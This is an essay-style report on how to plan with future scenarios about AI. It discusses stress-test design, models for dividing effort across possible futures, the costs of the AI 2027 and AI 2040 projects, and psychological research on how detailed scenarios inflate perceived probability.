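Planning for a single future also discourages people from checking whether they are in it. Someone who treats 2027 as certain has no reason to look for evidence about the date or to prepare for being wrong. A reader in the same discussion suggested comparing whole policies instead, such as preparing for an early date and changing course if it passes. This works best when the early work remains useful afterward. Forethought notes that research aimed at short timelines also trains people who can later move to other problems. It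 adds that some long-term work, such as building a safety community in China, cannot simply be postponed.

People can also abuse the argument by assuming whatever gives their work a purpose. A campaigner may plan only for futures in which governments cooperate, because the campaign is hopeless otherwise. If cooperation has a 20% chance, so does the future the plan is made for. But if the campaigner adds two more independent assumptions with the same odds, that chance falls to less than 1%.

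Even when the argument is sound, the futures where people have the most influence may not be the ones most worth studying. Installing untested controls gains the city £4 million on average if the pumps have a 20% chance of failing, but only £0.1 million if the chance is 7%. The study is worth £1.4 million in both cases. A donor who already knows what to fund in an early-AI future should fund it, and may learn more by studying a future in which the best action is unclear.

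### Choosing a scenario as one chooses a question

Bank regulators make a similar choice when they design stress tests. They describe a hypothetical crisis, ask each bank to estimate its losses, and often use the answers to decide how much capital the banks need. *Designing Stress Scenarios* (Parlatore and Philippon, 2019) models the test as a way to learn about the banks' weaknesses, so regulators choose a scenario according to what they want to learn.

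In the model, the regulator does not know how exposed each bank is to risks such as unemployment or falling share prices. A scenario sets the size of the shock for each risk. A bank's loss is the sum of its exposures, each multiplied by the size of the matching shock, and the bank reports an estimate of this loss with some error. The regulator combines the reports with its earlier beliefs using a Kalman filter, a standard method that gives more weight to whichever is more precise. The regulator can then order banks to reduce particular exposures, but large reductions cost disproportionately more than small ones.

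Suppose a bank loses £3 million for every extra percentage point of unemployment, and its estimates of the loss are typically wrong by £10 million. A regulator learns almost nothing from a scenario with one extra point, because the error is larger than the loss. With ten extra points, the loss is £30 million, three times the typical error. With forty, far beyond anything in the bank's records, the loss is £120 million but the error might be £200 million. So the regulator learns more from a more extreme scenario up to a point, and then less.

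Another problem with adding a fall in house prices to the same scenario is that the bank reports one total, so the regulator cannot easily tell how much of it comes from each shock. This matters less if banks that are vulnerable to one shock tend to be vulnerable to the other, because the regulator can then infer something about one exposure from the other.

Slides by Parlatore and Philippon (2020) describe two opposing forces that affect whether a regulator should concentrate the stress on a few risks or spread it over many. The better the regulator understands an exposure, the more closely the remedy can fit it, so learning more about a risk becomes more valuable as the regulator's knowledge of it grows. This favours concentrating. But the regulator then has to deal with the neglected risks through large, poorly informed cuts, which are expensive. If costs rise steeply enough with the size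 of the cut, it is better to learn something about every risk.

In the model, the regulator should also put more stress on risks it is more uncertain about and on those that many banks share. In the 2019 examples, a more expensive remedy always leads to more stress on the risk it addresses, since the regulator wants to avoid paying for the remedy needlessly. Over the much wider range of costs in the 2020 slides, stress sometimes rises with the remedy's cost and sometimes falls. The manual controls suggest this is probably because no result will persuade anyone to use a remedy that costs too much.

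Parlatore and Philippon (2025, Journal of Finance) find that information is more valuable for targeted interventions than for broad capital requirements. The same probably holds for AI policy. A government can build a larger emergency fund with only a rough idea of what might go wrong, but to regulate a particular use of AI, it needs to know much more about how that use could cause harm.

The model does not settle whether one scenario is better than several. Its examples use a single scenario, on the assumption that a second would cost too much, so "few or many" refers to the risks within that scenario. Other research on stress tests favours small sets of scenarios. *Designing Market Shock Scenarios* (Abdymomunov, Duan and colleagues, 2024) warns that a single scenario could miss vulnerabilities, and proposes a method for catching as much risk as possible with relatively few. *Feds Can Bank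 on Better Stress Tests* (Morales) reports on a study whose best model picked out the five worst outcomes about 95% of the time. The study's scenarios combined several shocks and captured more severe losses than the baseline scenarios of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator.

These studies looked for the worst losses, whereas Parlatore and Philippon's regulator wants to know where the losses come from. A scenario that combines several shocks may be good for the first purpose but poor for the second. Banks also have years of data on what happens to their loans when unemployment rises. A ministry has no comparable data on how its training scheme would fare once AI outperforms experts, so its estimates are likely to become unreliable much sooner as the scenario gets more extreme.

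Parlatore and Philippon remark in a footnote that a scenario has to be plausible if it is used to pass or fail banks, but not if it is used for learning. Officials could, for example, ask what would happen to the training scheme if income tax receipts halved in a year and nothing else changed. Nobody expects that future, but it would show how far the scheme depends on income tax. The Transformation Economy scenario is more believable, but it changes tax receipts, job losses and hiring at once, so if the scheme failed in it, officials would still have to work out why.

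## How should effort be divided between depth and breadth?

When Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a book about brain emulations, some readers were indignant because they expected the first human-level AI to be ordinary software. Book and Sword's *Why Does Research Clump?* quotes his reply. Hanson estimated that ordinary AI was getting at least 100 times as much attention as emulations, and he very much doubted that it was 100 times as likely to come first.

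Hanson also argued that people should give unlikely scenarios more attention than their probabilities alone would justify. The first people to study a scenario find the easy insights, and once many have worked on it, one more person adds little. He had seen sharply diminishing returns even while writing his own book. Even if emulations were only 1% as likely as ordinary AI, he would want "much more than 1% of thinkers" to study them.

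The same reasoning applies to a single team choosing between depth and breadth. Spending nearly all its time on one future produces a detailed scenario, and splitting its time evenly among several produces a scenario set.

### A model of divided effort

Anders Sandberg, who reviewed Hanson's book, shared this intuition and tested it with a small model in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*. Exactly one of N possible scenarios will happen, and a team has one unit of effort to divide among them beforehand. The value of its work is the square root of the effort it put into the scenario that happens, and its work on the others is wasted. Putting all the effort into the right scenario produces a value of 1, and putting in a quarter produces 0.5. Returns therefore diminish, with the first quarter of the effort producing as much value as the other three quarters together.

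Sandberg drew the probabilities at random many times and tried different ways of dividing the effort. With two scenarios and known probabilities, an even split earned 0.71 on average. Favouring the likelier scenario earned up to about 0.8 and beat the even split about three times in four. Ignoring the less likely scenario entirely earned 0.75, which is still more than the even split. With 100 scenarios, the even split did better in a sizable fraction of the runs but earned less on average.

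Sandberg remarked that these results did not fit his or Hanson's intuitions at all. Diminishing returns alone were not enough to make spreading effort out the best policy.

### Why the odds get squared

Suppose the tax office's analysts have 100 days to study three possible futures for the helpline. Automation has a 60% chance, a flood of calls from taxpayers' AI assistants has 30%, and the abolition of most tax returns has 10%. The analysts have divided their days well when they would gain nothing by moving a day from any one future to another.

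If the value of studying a future grows with the square root of the days spent on it, an extra day adds half as much when that future has already had four times as many days. The day is useful only if that future happens, so its value has to be multiplied by the probability. A future that is twice as likely as another should therefore get four times as many days.

The team chooses the shares *aᵢ*, which add up to 1, to maximise Σ Pᵢ√aᵢ. A little more effort on scenario *i* adds Pᵢ/(2√aᵢ) per unit. At the best division this is equal for every scenario, so √aᵢ is proportional to Pᵢ, and aᵢ is proportional to Pᵢ². In Sandberg's simulations, the average payoff also peaks when the effort on each scenario is roughly proportional to the square of its probability.

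If the payoff is effort to the power *b*, the same steps make effort proportional to the probability to the power 1/(1 − *b*). A square-root payoff is the case where *b* is one half. As *b* approaches zero, effort becomes proportional to probability, as it is with a logarithmic payoff. If *b* is −1, the team is reducing a shortfall that halves whenever it doubles its effort.

| Returns | What each doubling of effort adds | Automation (60%) | Flood (30%) | Abolition (10%) |
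|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | More than the last doubling | 78 days | 20 days | 2 days |
| Logarithm | The same as the last doubling | 60 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| *b* = −1 | Half as much as the last doubling | 47 days | 33 days | 19 days |

The top row amounts to one detailed scenario with a sketch beside it, and the bottom row is much closer to a scenario set.

Hanson's claim needs returns that diminish faster than logarithmic returns. If ordinary AI is 100 times as likely as emulations, then emulations should get about one thinker in 10,000 with square-root returns, about 1% with logarithmic returns, and about 9% with *b* = −1. His observation that ordinary AI gets 100 times the attention is also ambiguous, because with square-root returns that ratio is right if ordinary AI is ten times as likely.

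Elsewhere Hanson has recommended the logarithmic answer. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that if 100 books about future scenarios are worth writing, every scenario with at least a 1% chance should have one. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said effort should start out in proportion to each scenario's probability.

### Which curve is right?

Nobody has measured how fast the returns to scenario work fall, but a team can ask whether it learned more or less from its last doubling of effort than from the one before. When the aim is to find faults in a plan, it has often learned less, as happened with retraining. In his proposal for a second scenario study, included with George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, Hanson wrote that broad, qualitative exploration had been the most efficient way to learn about emulations, because formal models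 were slow and narrow by comparison. Sandberg also thinks that returns to most kinds of forecasting diminish strongly. Adding that belief to his model led him to agree with Hanson that people should stop clustering on favourite scenarios.

Persuasion may work differently. Austin Chen, commenting on Manifund's fundraising page *AI Futures Project* (2025), recalled being a bit unimpressed by an early preview of *AI 2027*, which seemed to him to have too many people working on it. By launch, it was polished and well received. If readers pass on only the most gripping scenario they have seen, the last month of work may matter more than the first, and a team that wants attention has good reason to concentrate on one scenario.

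A team that doesn't know which returns curve applies can reasonably divide its effort in proportion to each scenario's probability. In the helpline example, if returns follow the square root, the 60/30/10 split earns 97% of the best possible payoff. If *b* is −1, that split leaves an average shortfall 12% above the minimum, while the 78/20/2 split leaves one more than two and a half times the minimum, mostly because it leaves the office badly prepared for abolition.

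These formulas break down for very unlikely futures. Taken literally, the logarithm makes it infinitely bad not to have studied a future that then happens, so even an alien invasion would need some study. In practice, planners know something useful about most futures before they start, so futures below some probability aren't worth extra study.

### When the probabilities are guesses

Sandberg's first results assumed that the team knew the true probabilities. When he instead gave the team random guesses unrelated to the truth, an even split became the best choice. The loss from following the guesses was mild, though. With two scenarios, an even split yields 0.71, compared with 0.67 for dividing effort in proportion to a random guess.

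The loss is small because a team that concentrates on one scenario usually picks the wrong one but does very well when it picks the right one. Sandberg compares this to the forecaster with one big idea, who occasionally turns out to have analysed the real future in great detail and gets "intensely lauded". This is a reason for caution about the good record of *What 2026 looks like*. If many people had written equally detailed stories in 2021, one would probably have turned out accurate by luck. Few did, so luck explains less of its record than it otherwise might.

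Sandberg also tested estimates that mixed truth with noise. When the estimates were half truth, the best power was still about two. When they contained less truth, the best power was roughly four times the share of truth, so a team whose estimates are one quarter truth should divide its effort in proportion to them. This rule cannot hold for shares of truth far above one half, because the best power is exactly two when the probabilities are known.

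The tax office can get a similar effect by correcting its estimates before using them. If the analysts think their 60/30/10 forecast is half guesswork, they can average it with an even split, which gives about 47%, 32% and 22%. Squaring these and rescaling gives 60, 27 and 13 days, which is close to the original forecast but still more concentrated than the corrected odds. Poor knowledge therefore supports Hanson only to the extent that people's stated odds are more extreme than their evidence justifies. Such overconfidence is probably common in AI forecasts, as the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians suggests.

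A team could also spend part of its budget on better probability estimates and the rest on the scenarios, but Sandberg found this "surprisingly inefficient". With two scenarios, even perfect knowledge of the odds only raises the average payoff from 0.71 to 0.81, so it is not worth more than about a quarter of the budget. In his simulations with 100 scenarios, spending on the odds helped only when information about them was easy to get, and then a small share of the budget was enough. When it was hard to get, the best policy was to spend nothing on the odds and spread the effort evenly across the scenarios. This problem doesn't apply to probabilities that somebody else has already worked out, because using them takes almost none of the team's budget. Hanson told Horgan that he wanted betting markets on which technologies would arrive when.

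### What the model leaves out

Sandberg's model gives every future equal stakes. If the office would lose four times as much by being unprepared for a flood of calls as by being unprepared for automation, the flood's 30% probability carries twice the weight of automation's 60%. With square-root returns, the best split of days squares that ratio, so the flood should get four times as many days. Squaring also magnifies errors in the stakes. If the true ratio of losses was two instead of four, the two futures should have received the same number of days.

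Hanson told AI Impacts that decisions about effort should include "some kicker for extremity of consequences", but only a tentative one, because nobody knows how extreme a scenario is until they have explored it. For AI, this extra weight usually moves effort from the most likely futures towards the most dangerous ones. It can also move too much. Hanson complained in 2019 that worries about dangerous AI took up far too much of the time people spent thinking about the future. That example is weak now, because he thought human-level AI was at least a century away and AI has since advanced much faster than he expected. But people could still end up giving nearly all their attention to one frightening scenario.

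The model also assumes that a team learns something from the first hour. Suppose instead that analysts must read for two months before they can write anything useful about a future, and that the payoff is the square root of the time they spend after that. They have 24 months and many equally likely futures to study. If they started on 12, they would spend all their time reading and the payoff would be zero. Four futures at six months each give a total payoff of 8, six at four months each give 8.5, and eight at three months each give 8 again. The best number is six, half of the 12 they have time to start, and it is always half with square-root returns and equal odds. A minimum effort therefore favours depth.

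The case for depth is stronger for some questions than others, because the minimum effort needed may be minutes for an empty slogan and months for the hidden-chips estimate. Hanson accepted that some topics need a minimum number of people working on them, but saw little evidence that the study of future scenarios does.

Analysis of one future should also apply to similar ones. Suppose two similar futures have a 30% chance each, and a third, very different one has 40%. If the value of work on a future grows with the square root of the effort spent, and nothing learned about one future applies to another, the 40% future gets 47% of the effort, more than either of the others. If everything learned about one of the similar futures also applies to the other, the pair counts as a single 60% future, and the 40% future's share falls to 31%. Overlap therefore favours detailed work on a scenario with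 many similar ones, even if an isolated scenario is more likely.

The strongest support for Hanson comes from counting the work other people have already done. Suppose three futures have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and other researchers have put 90 years of work into the likeliest, nine into the 30% future and one into the 10% future. A new team has ten years of work to allocate. With logarithmic returns, it should put six years into the 30% future, four into the 10% future and none into the likeliest. With square-root returns, it should put nine years into the 30% future, one into the 10% future and again none into the likeliest. So even if the field should concentrate on likely futures, a small team that arrives late may do best by studying a less likely one.

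This assumes that the earlier work is good and that the new team can use it. The historian who writes Book and Sword points out that people are bad at seeing the weaknesses in their own ideas, so progress is more reliable when many critics work on the same problem. *AI 2027* benefited from this. Hundreds of people reviewed the text, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, and outside critics kept checking it after publication. An unusual scenario attracts fewer people able to check it. A second team on a popular scenario may therefore help more by criticizing it than by writing another version.

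### What a detailed scenario costs

The budget in Sandberg's model is abstract, but some real costs can be estimated. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that it had been "sinking most of our time" into *AI 2040* for a year. If its seven staff spent two-thirds of that year on it, the project took between four and five person-years. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set out a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 staff, or roughly $320,000 each. At that rate *AI 2040* cost about $1.5 million, though this is a rough guess because the AI Futures Project's costs may differ and outsiders also contributed.

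*AI 2027* also needed many contributors. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite it in a more engaging style, Lightcone Infrastructure built the website, and FutureSearch supplied independent forecasts.

One determined person can work out a future scenario for much less money. Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he had never had support for his work on the future, including the years he spent on *The Age of Em*. He then got a grant to study a second scenario, in which AI develops as software steadily accumulates and no single group controls it. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* lists the grant as $277,435 over three years. The money covered just under four months of Hanson's time a year, plus an assistant. On these figures, the cost of *AI 2040*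 could have funded about five such studies.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation, did not necessarily think Hanson's scenario was the most likely. It worried mainly that the scenario might, in hindsight, look foreseeably very unlikely, for instance because advanced AI turned out to be very different from other software. It thought the risk was worth taking because it wanted many scenarios analysed, and because the work might help people think about AI in general and give others a model to follow. The worry has proved reasonable, since developers now get most of a system's abilities by training one very large model rather than by writing and accumulating them piece by piece.

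The five studies would not have replaced *AI 2040*. Hanson proposed to describe what would probably happen, whereas *AI 2040* is a plan for governments. Such a plan may need a lot of work before it is useful at all, because a treaty with one unworkable clause can fail entirely.

### Would the effort do more in direct policy work?

Many people in AI safety think the field already has enough research of every kind, detailed or rough. *An Activist View of AI Governance* estimates that there are three AI governance researchers for every advocate, argues that this ratio should be reversed, and calls most of the research too abstract to help much in politics. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* puts the ratio in American AI safety at about 3.6 to one. It also says that in 2023 the AI industry met with the European Commission about AI seven times as often as civil society did,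 and argues that governance work should be judged by the minds it changes.

Hanson's neglect argument about emulations also applies here. Suppose that plans and advocacy multiply each other's value, so that either is worthless without the other. If returns to both fall at the same rate, effort should be split equally between them. With three researchers for every advocate, an extra advocate would then add three times as much as an extra researcher. The true relationship is surely messier, since a good plan stays useful for years and several advocates can use the same one, but a three-to-one ratio still needs some justification.

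This doesn't mean that scenario writers should stop. They are a small part of the research side, and their work is closer to advocacy than most research is. On its Manifund fundraising page, the AI Futures Project reported about a million visitors to the *AI 2027* website within months, and invitations to speak at influential organisations. It also described about 35 tabletop exercises, which spread by word of mouth, and two participants said the exercises had changed their careers. Few policy papers get that much response. The exercises probably improved the group's research too, because the officials and company staff who take part show the writers what they have overlooked.

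Even the group's supporters thought the balance could be better. Neel Nanda, who gave a small donation, said on the same page that he would be much more optimistic about the group's influence on policy if it hired someone with substantial lobbying experience. Chen doubted that the team should hire more researchers next, since it already had many, and suggested people who could produce good material for a wide audience.

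Alexander defends the year spent on *AI 2040* by citing the economist Milton Friedman's remark that real political change happens only in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. In *Introducing Plan A*, he asks readers who dislike the plan what they expect the government to do instead when the crisis comes. This is a good argument for preparing one detailed plan in advance, but a weaker one for preparing a second of the same size. Officials in a crisis will have time for only a few plans, and by then the main shortage may be of people they trust to explain them.

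The group has not decided whether to write another big scenario, and said in its announcement that "these megaprojects take so much time". By the group's own forecasts, time is a serious constraint, since a project that took as long as *AI 2040* and began in December 2026 would come out a month after Kokotajlo's latest median date for fully automated coding.

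## Does detail make a future seem likelier than it is?

The formulas for dividing effort need a probability for each future. Planners often estimate those probabilities after reading or writing about only some of the futures, so a detailed scenario can influence the probabilities used to decide how much detail to give it. If a year's work on one future makes it seem likelier than it is, the team will conclude that it chose well and may spend the next year on the same future.

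Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more likely to come true. The director of the tax office might consider the prediction that AI will answer most of the helpline's calls by 2031. A longer version adds that the office will install an AI system in March 2028. The longer prediction cannot come true unless the shorter one does, so it cannot be likelier. People who judge a combination of events likelier than one of those events alone commit the *conjunction fallacy*.

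### The forecasters in Istanbul

Professional forecasters make this mistake too. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a study of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts who worked for companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would completely suspend relations, also in 1983. Everyone chose from nine values, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

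The average estimate (a geometric mean, which keeps a few high answers from dominating) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The combination should have had the lower estimate, but its estimate was more than three times as high. The inconsistency is even larger if relations could also have broken down for other reasons. For example, if the forecasters thought that half of all possible breaks would follow an invasion of Poland, they should have given the combination 0.07%, and 0.47% is nearly seven times that.

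The gaps were smaller for other pairs of questions. The forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of that fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect this gap was smaller because anyone who imagines a huge fall in consumption thinks of high prices anyway. Canadian students put the chance of a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, and the chance of a Californian earthquake that causes such a flood at 3.1%.

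Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Similarly, readers of a detailed scenario see the outcome together with its causes, and nobody asks them how likely they would have found it without the story.

The two averages in Istanbul cannot both be right, but the study does not show which was further off. The people who saw only the suspension may have given too low a figure because they didn't think of Poland. Suppose the true chance of a suspension was 0.5%, and half of that came from a possible invasion. Then 0.14% was much too low for a suspension for any reason. The other average, 0.47%, was nearly double the correct 0.25% for a suspension after an invasion, but almost exactly right for a suspension for any reason. So a reader who finds a detailed scenario convincing may be right to raise their estimate of the general outcome, such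 as AI escaping human control, and wrong only to attach the new figure to that particular story.

### Why causes are so convincing

Not every added detail has this effect. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The longer statement was chosen by 58%. When the person over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr G., only 29% chose the longer statement. The students were responding to the connection between age and heart attacks, which was absent when the two facts were about different men.

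Tversky and Kahneman think people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that when the first probability is high, it pulls up their estimate of the second. A reader of *AI 2027* may think that if China steals OpenBrain's best model, the race between the two countries will very probably speed up. That is reasonable, but a theft followed by a faster race is no more likely than the theft alone.

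Adding a motive can also make an event seem likelier. Students read about a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, then ranked several possible findings by likelihood. In one group, which saw the statement that he had killed one of his employees, 23% ranked it as likelier than his being a drug addict. In another group, which saw that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to make an act seem likelier when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and is one people would not have thought of themselves. Good scenario writers look for steps with these same qualities.

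A story can also make a plan look safer than it is. Suppose a treaty between the United States and China needs ten things to go right, each 93% likely given the earlier ones. The treaty then has a 48% chance of success. But success is a single story in which every step is probable, while failure is split among ten stories, each with at most a 7% chance. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probabilities from scenarios will overestimate a plan's chance of success. This is a particular danger with works like *AI 2040*, which follow one plan to a good ending.

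### Do people just misunderstand the question?

The most famous example of the conjunction fallacy is about a person, not the future. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that she studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then rank several statements about her by probability. Between 80% and 90% rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller".

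Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many of these people are sensibly answering a different question, because "probable" can also mean plausible or believable. People who have just read a description of Linda will assume that it matters, so they will choose a meaning of "probable" that makes use of it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word to an imaginary foreigner who did not know it. Only seven of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common explanation was "possibility".

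Hertwig and Gigerenzer then varied the wording of the problem with other students.

| What the students did | Share who committed the fallacy |
|---|---|
| Ranked the statements by "probability" | 82% to 88% |
| Rated how typical Linda was of each group, then ranked the statements by "probability" | 59% (27% when thinking aloud) |
| Estimated the "probability" for one woman drawn at random from 200 like Linda | 67% |
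| Estimated how many of 200 such women were bank tellers, feminists or both | 0% and 13%, in two experiments |

They estimate that asking for numbers instead of rankings explains a little under half of the difference between the top and bottom rows. They attribute the rest to replacing the word "probability" with a count.

Bets should avoid confusion over the word "probable", since a person who wants to win money has no reason to care what it means. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues used bets and unambiguous wording, and found the fallacy as often as with the usual instructions. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson designed their bets so that people would not read "A" as "A without B", and still saw frequent mistakes. However, Hertwig and Gigerenzer point out that in Tversky and Kahneman's own experiments, a betting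 version of the Linda problem cut the rate of the fallacy from 89% to 56%.

Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman also tried to settle part of the dispute together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports experiments that asked participants how many of 100 people like Linda fitted various descriptions. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, so he proposed clearer phrases such as "bank tellers who are feminists". Asking for counts did not remove the conjunction effect. But when the researchers dropped the unrelated descriptions from the list, the effect disappeared with Hertwig's phrases, and the two sides interpreted this differently.

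Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with a much larger sample of 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They showed each person one description of Linda and asked for one count. The average estimate was about 10 in 100 for bank tellers, but about 19 in 100 for people who were both bank tellers and feminists. Using one of Hertwig's phrases, "bank tellers and are feminists", made no difference. The same participants also read about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. They guessed that 18 in 100 people like James were Republicans and 15 in 100 were both Republicans and artists, so these answers were consistent. The original experiments had sometimes found the fallacy with James too.

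Misunderstanding therefore explains a good deal of the effect in the Linda problem, but asking a clear question does not always remove the effect. The objection fits the Istanbul study less well, because professional forecasters were choosing percentages from a scale. But none of these later studies repeated the Istanbul experiment with counts instead of percentages, so it is unknown how much of its threefold gap would remain.

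People who plan with scenarios can make bad decisions if they misunderstand what someone means by "probable." Suppose a minister reads *AI 2027* and tells an adviser that it seems quite probable, meaning that it is easy to believe. If the adviser writes down 50% and uses that figure to divide a budget, the money goes to the wrong places, even though the minister made no error of logic. An adviser who asks "In how many of 100 possible futures would this happen?" is less likely to get an answer about believability.

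### Believing what one has explained

The forecasters in Istanbul read a single sentence about Poland, while the writer of a detailed scenario spends months imagining its events. People judge an outcome more likely the more easily they can imagine how it would happen, a rule of thumb psychologists call the *simulation heuristic*. It is often reasonable, since many likely things are easy to imagine, but it misleads people when an outcome is easy to imagine only because they have practised imagining it.

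Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked some students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine his opponent, Gerald Ford, winning. Students thought the result they had imagined was likelier, and later research suggests that imagining an event repeatedly strengthens the effect.

Explaining an event has a similar effect. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an earlier experiment in which participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients, then explained why a patient might later commit suicide or give money to the Peace Corps. They knew the researchers had made up the event but still came to think it more likely. In another experiment, people who had explained a theory were still more confident in it a week later.

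Koehler (1991) reviewed such studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and concluded that explaining how something could happen raises people's confidence in it because they temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. This assumption changes how they see the problem, which evidence they look for and how they weigh it, so they give rival possibilities less consideration. On this account, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. The *AI 2027* team did this repeatedly when they wrote a history of 2027 that took their history of 2026 as given.

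The experiments do not show that everyone who becomes more confident while writing a scenario is mistaken. Carroll's students learned nothing new about the election by imagining its result, but a scenario writer may have good reason to think an outcome likelier after learning from engineers that an apparent obstacle is easy to overcome. The writer's confidence will probably rise even without such a discovery. Writers can check this by asking which new fact justifies the higher estimate. If they can't name one, the increase probably comes from writing the scenario.

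### Explaining something else as well

Hirt and Markman tested a remedy. They gave students the records of two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful. Each record included four answers to a test of whether the firefighter preferred risky or cautious actions. Two answers were risky and two cautious in both records, so they gave no evidence of a link between risk-taking and success. Some students explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others why they might make worse ones, and others why risk-taking might make no difference. A control group did mathematics problems instead. Everyone then gave their own opinion on a scale from 1 (risk-takers do much worse) to 13 (much better), with 7 for no relationship.

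| What the students explained | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 |
| Why risk-takers do worse | 5.9 |
| Why it makes no difference | 8.1 |
| Why risk-takers do better | 10.1 |
| Any two of these, one after the other | 8.2 to 8.9 |

Explaining one relationship moved students' opinions by about two points. Students who explained a second relationship as well ended up close to those who had explained none, whichever pair they wrote about and in whichever order. They had not simply averaged their two explanations. When they gave reasons for their opinions, they mentioned relationships they had never explained as often as those they had. Thinking of one alternative apparently led them to think of others.

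The students who had explained one relationship were about as sure of their opinions as those who had explained none or two. So scenario writers cannot detect this bias by asking themselves how certain they feel, because their estimates can shift a lot without their confidence changing.

Explaining two relationships only cancelled the harm. Students who did so were no nearer to 7, the answer that the records supported, than students who had done mathematics problems. If scenarios work the same way, a ministry that reads two contrasting ones may end up with roughly the probabilities it started with. That does no damage when officials want to find faults in a plan, but it gives them little reason to expect better forecasts from a set of scenarios.

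The remedy may not always work completely either. In an earlier version of the firefighter experiment, the psychologist Craig Anderson found that writing a second explanation reduced the bias, but people still leaned towards their first. Anderson also asked some participants to explain both possibilities before they saw any records, and this protected their later judgments just as well. A team could do the same by writing a page on each of several futures before choosing one to work out in detail.

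The alternative has to be believable. In their third experiment, Hirt and Markman found that how plausible people thought the other outcome was affected how well the remedy worked. This is a problem for a team that writes one long scenario and adds a few short ones for balance. The long one explains why each event follows from the last, and the short ones may seem less convincing beside it. The students spent similar effort on both of their explanations, so the experiments do not show whether a one-page alternative can offset a scenario that took a year to write.

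### Remedies for one detailed AI scenario

The AI Futures Project lists drawbacks of its own method, two of them psychological. One is *illusory confidence*, in which writers can become surer of their views because they have made them concrete, while remaining confused about parts of the story they skipped. The project thinks this is partly unavoidable, but that a scenario still reduces confusion more than abstract arguments do. It reports no test of that comparison.

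The group calls *anchoring*, or staying too close to the first number or story one was given, "perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario". Even a best guess about the future may be unlikely, so a policy that suits only that guess will probably fail. In a footnote, the group mentions the simulation heuristic and accepts that working out a story in great detail can lead its writers to overestimate how likely it is. Knowing about this problem may not be enough to avoid it. Tversky and Kahneman found that doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability did no better than beginners when they could not see both versions of a question.

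One remedy is to put probabilities in footnotes and supplements. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that numbers help if they make people compare the whole with the part. When students estimated what percentage of the men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage had had heart attacks and were over 55, 65% gave a higher figure for the combination. The share fell to 31% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when they estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% when they did both.

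A note that gives a 38% chance to one event in a story does not show how unlikely the whole sequence is. Counts would show this better. To use invented figures, a scenario could open by saying that AI does all the coding at a leading company by the end of 2027 in 26 of 100 possible futures, that China has also stolen the company's best model in ten of those 26, and that the rest of the story follows in one of those ten. Readers would then see how much each added event lowers the probability. Such a note may still fail when a story fits people's expectations very well. Tversky and Kahneman had much less success correcting people's answers to the Linda problem than to the health survey, even when they spelled out the logical argument.

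*AI 2027* also has a second ending, and another of Hirt and Markman's experiments tested whether explaining a second outcome weakens belief in the first. Students read about an upcoming football match between two school teams, Norwood and Medway, and explained one or two possible results. The researchers combined their predictions into a score that was negative if they favoured Norwood and positive if they favoured Medway. Students who explained a convincing Norwood win scored −0.58, and those who explained a narrow one scored −0.25. Those who explained both scored −0.01, so even explaining two versions of a Norwood win weakened the belief that Norwood would win. The Medway results are less clear. Students who explained both kinds of Medway win scored 0.10, compared with 0.40 for a convincing win alone, but those who explained only a narrow win scored 0.12.

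By analogy, two endings might weaken readers' belief in the history they share. But everyone knows that the other team could win a football match, so thinking about a different score easily brings that to mind. Readers who compare the endings of *AI 2027* may instead argue about whether OpenBrain should slow down, and take the story's dates for granted. The students also wrote their own explanations, whereas readers of *AI 2027* only read the two endings. A scenario in which AI coding stalls for several years would more directly test the assumption that both endings share.

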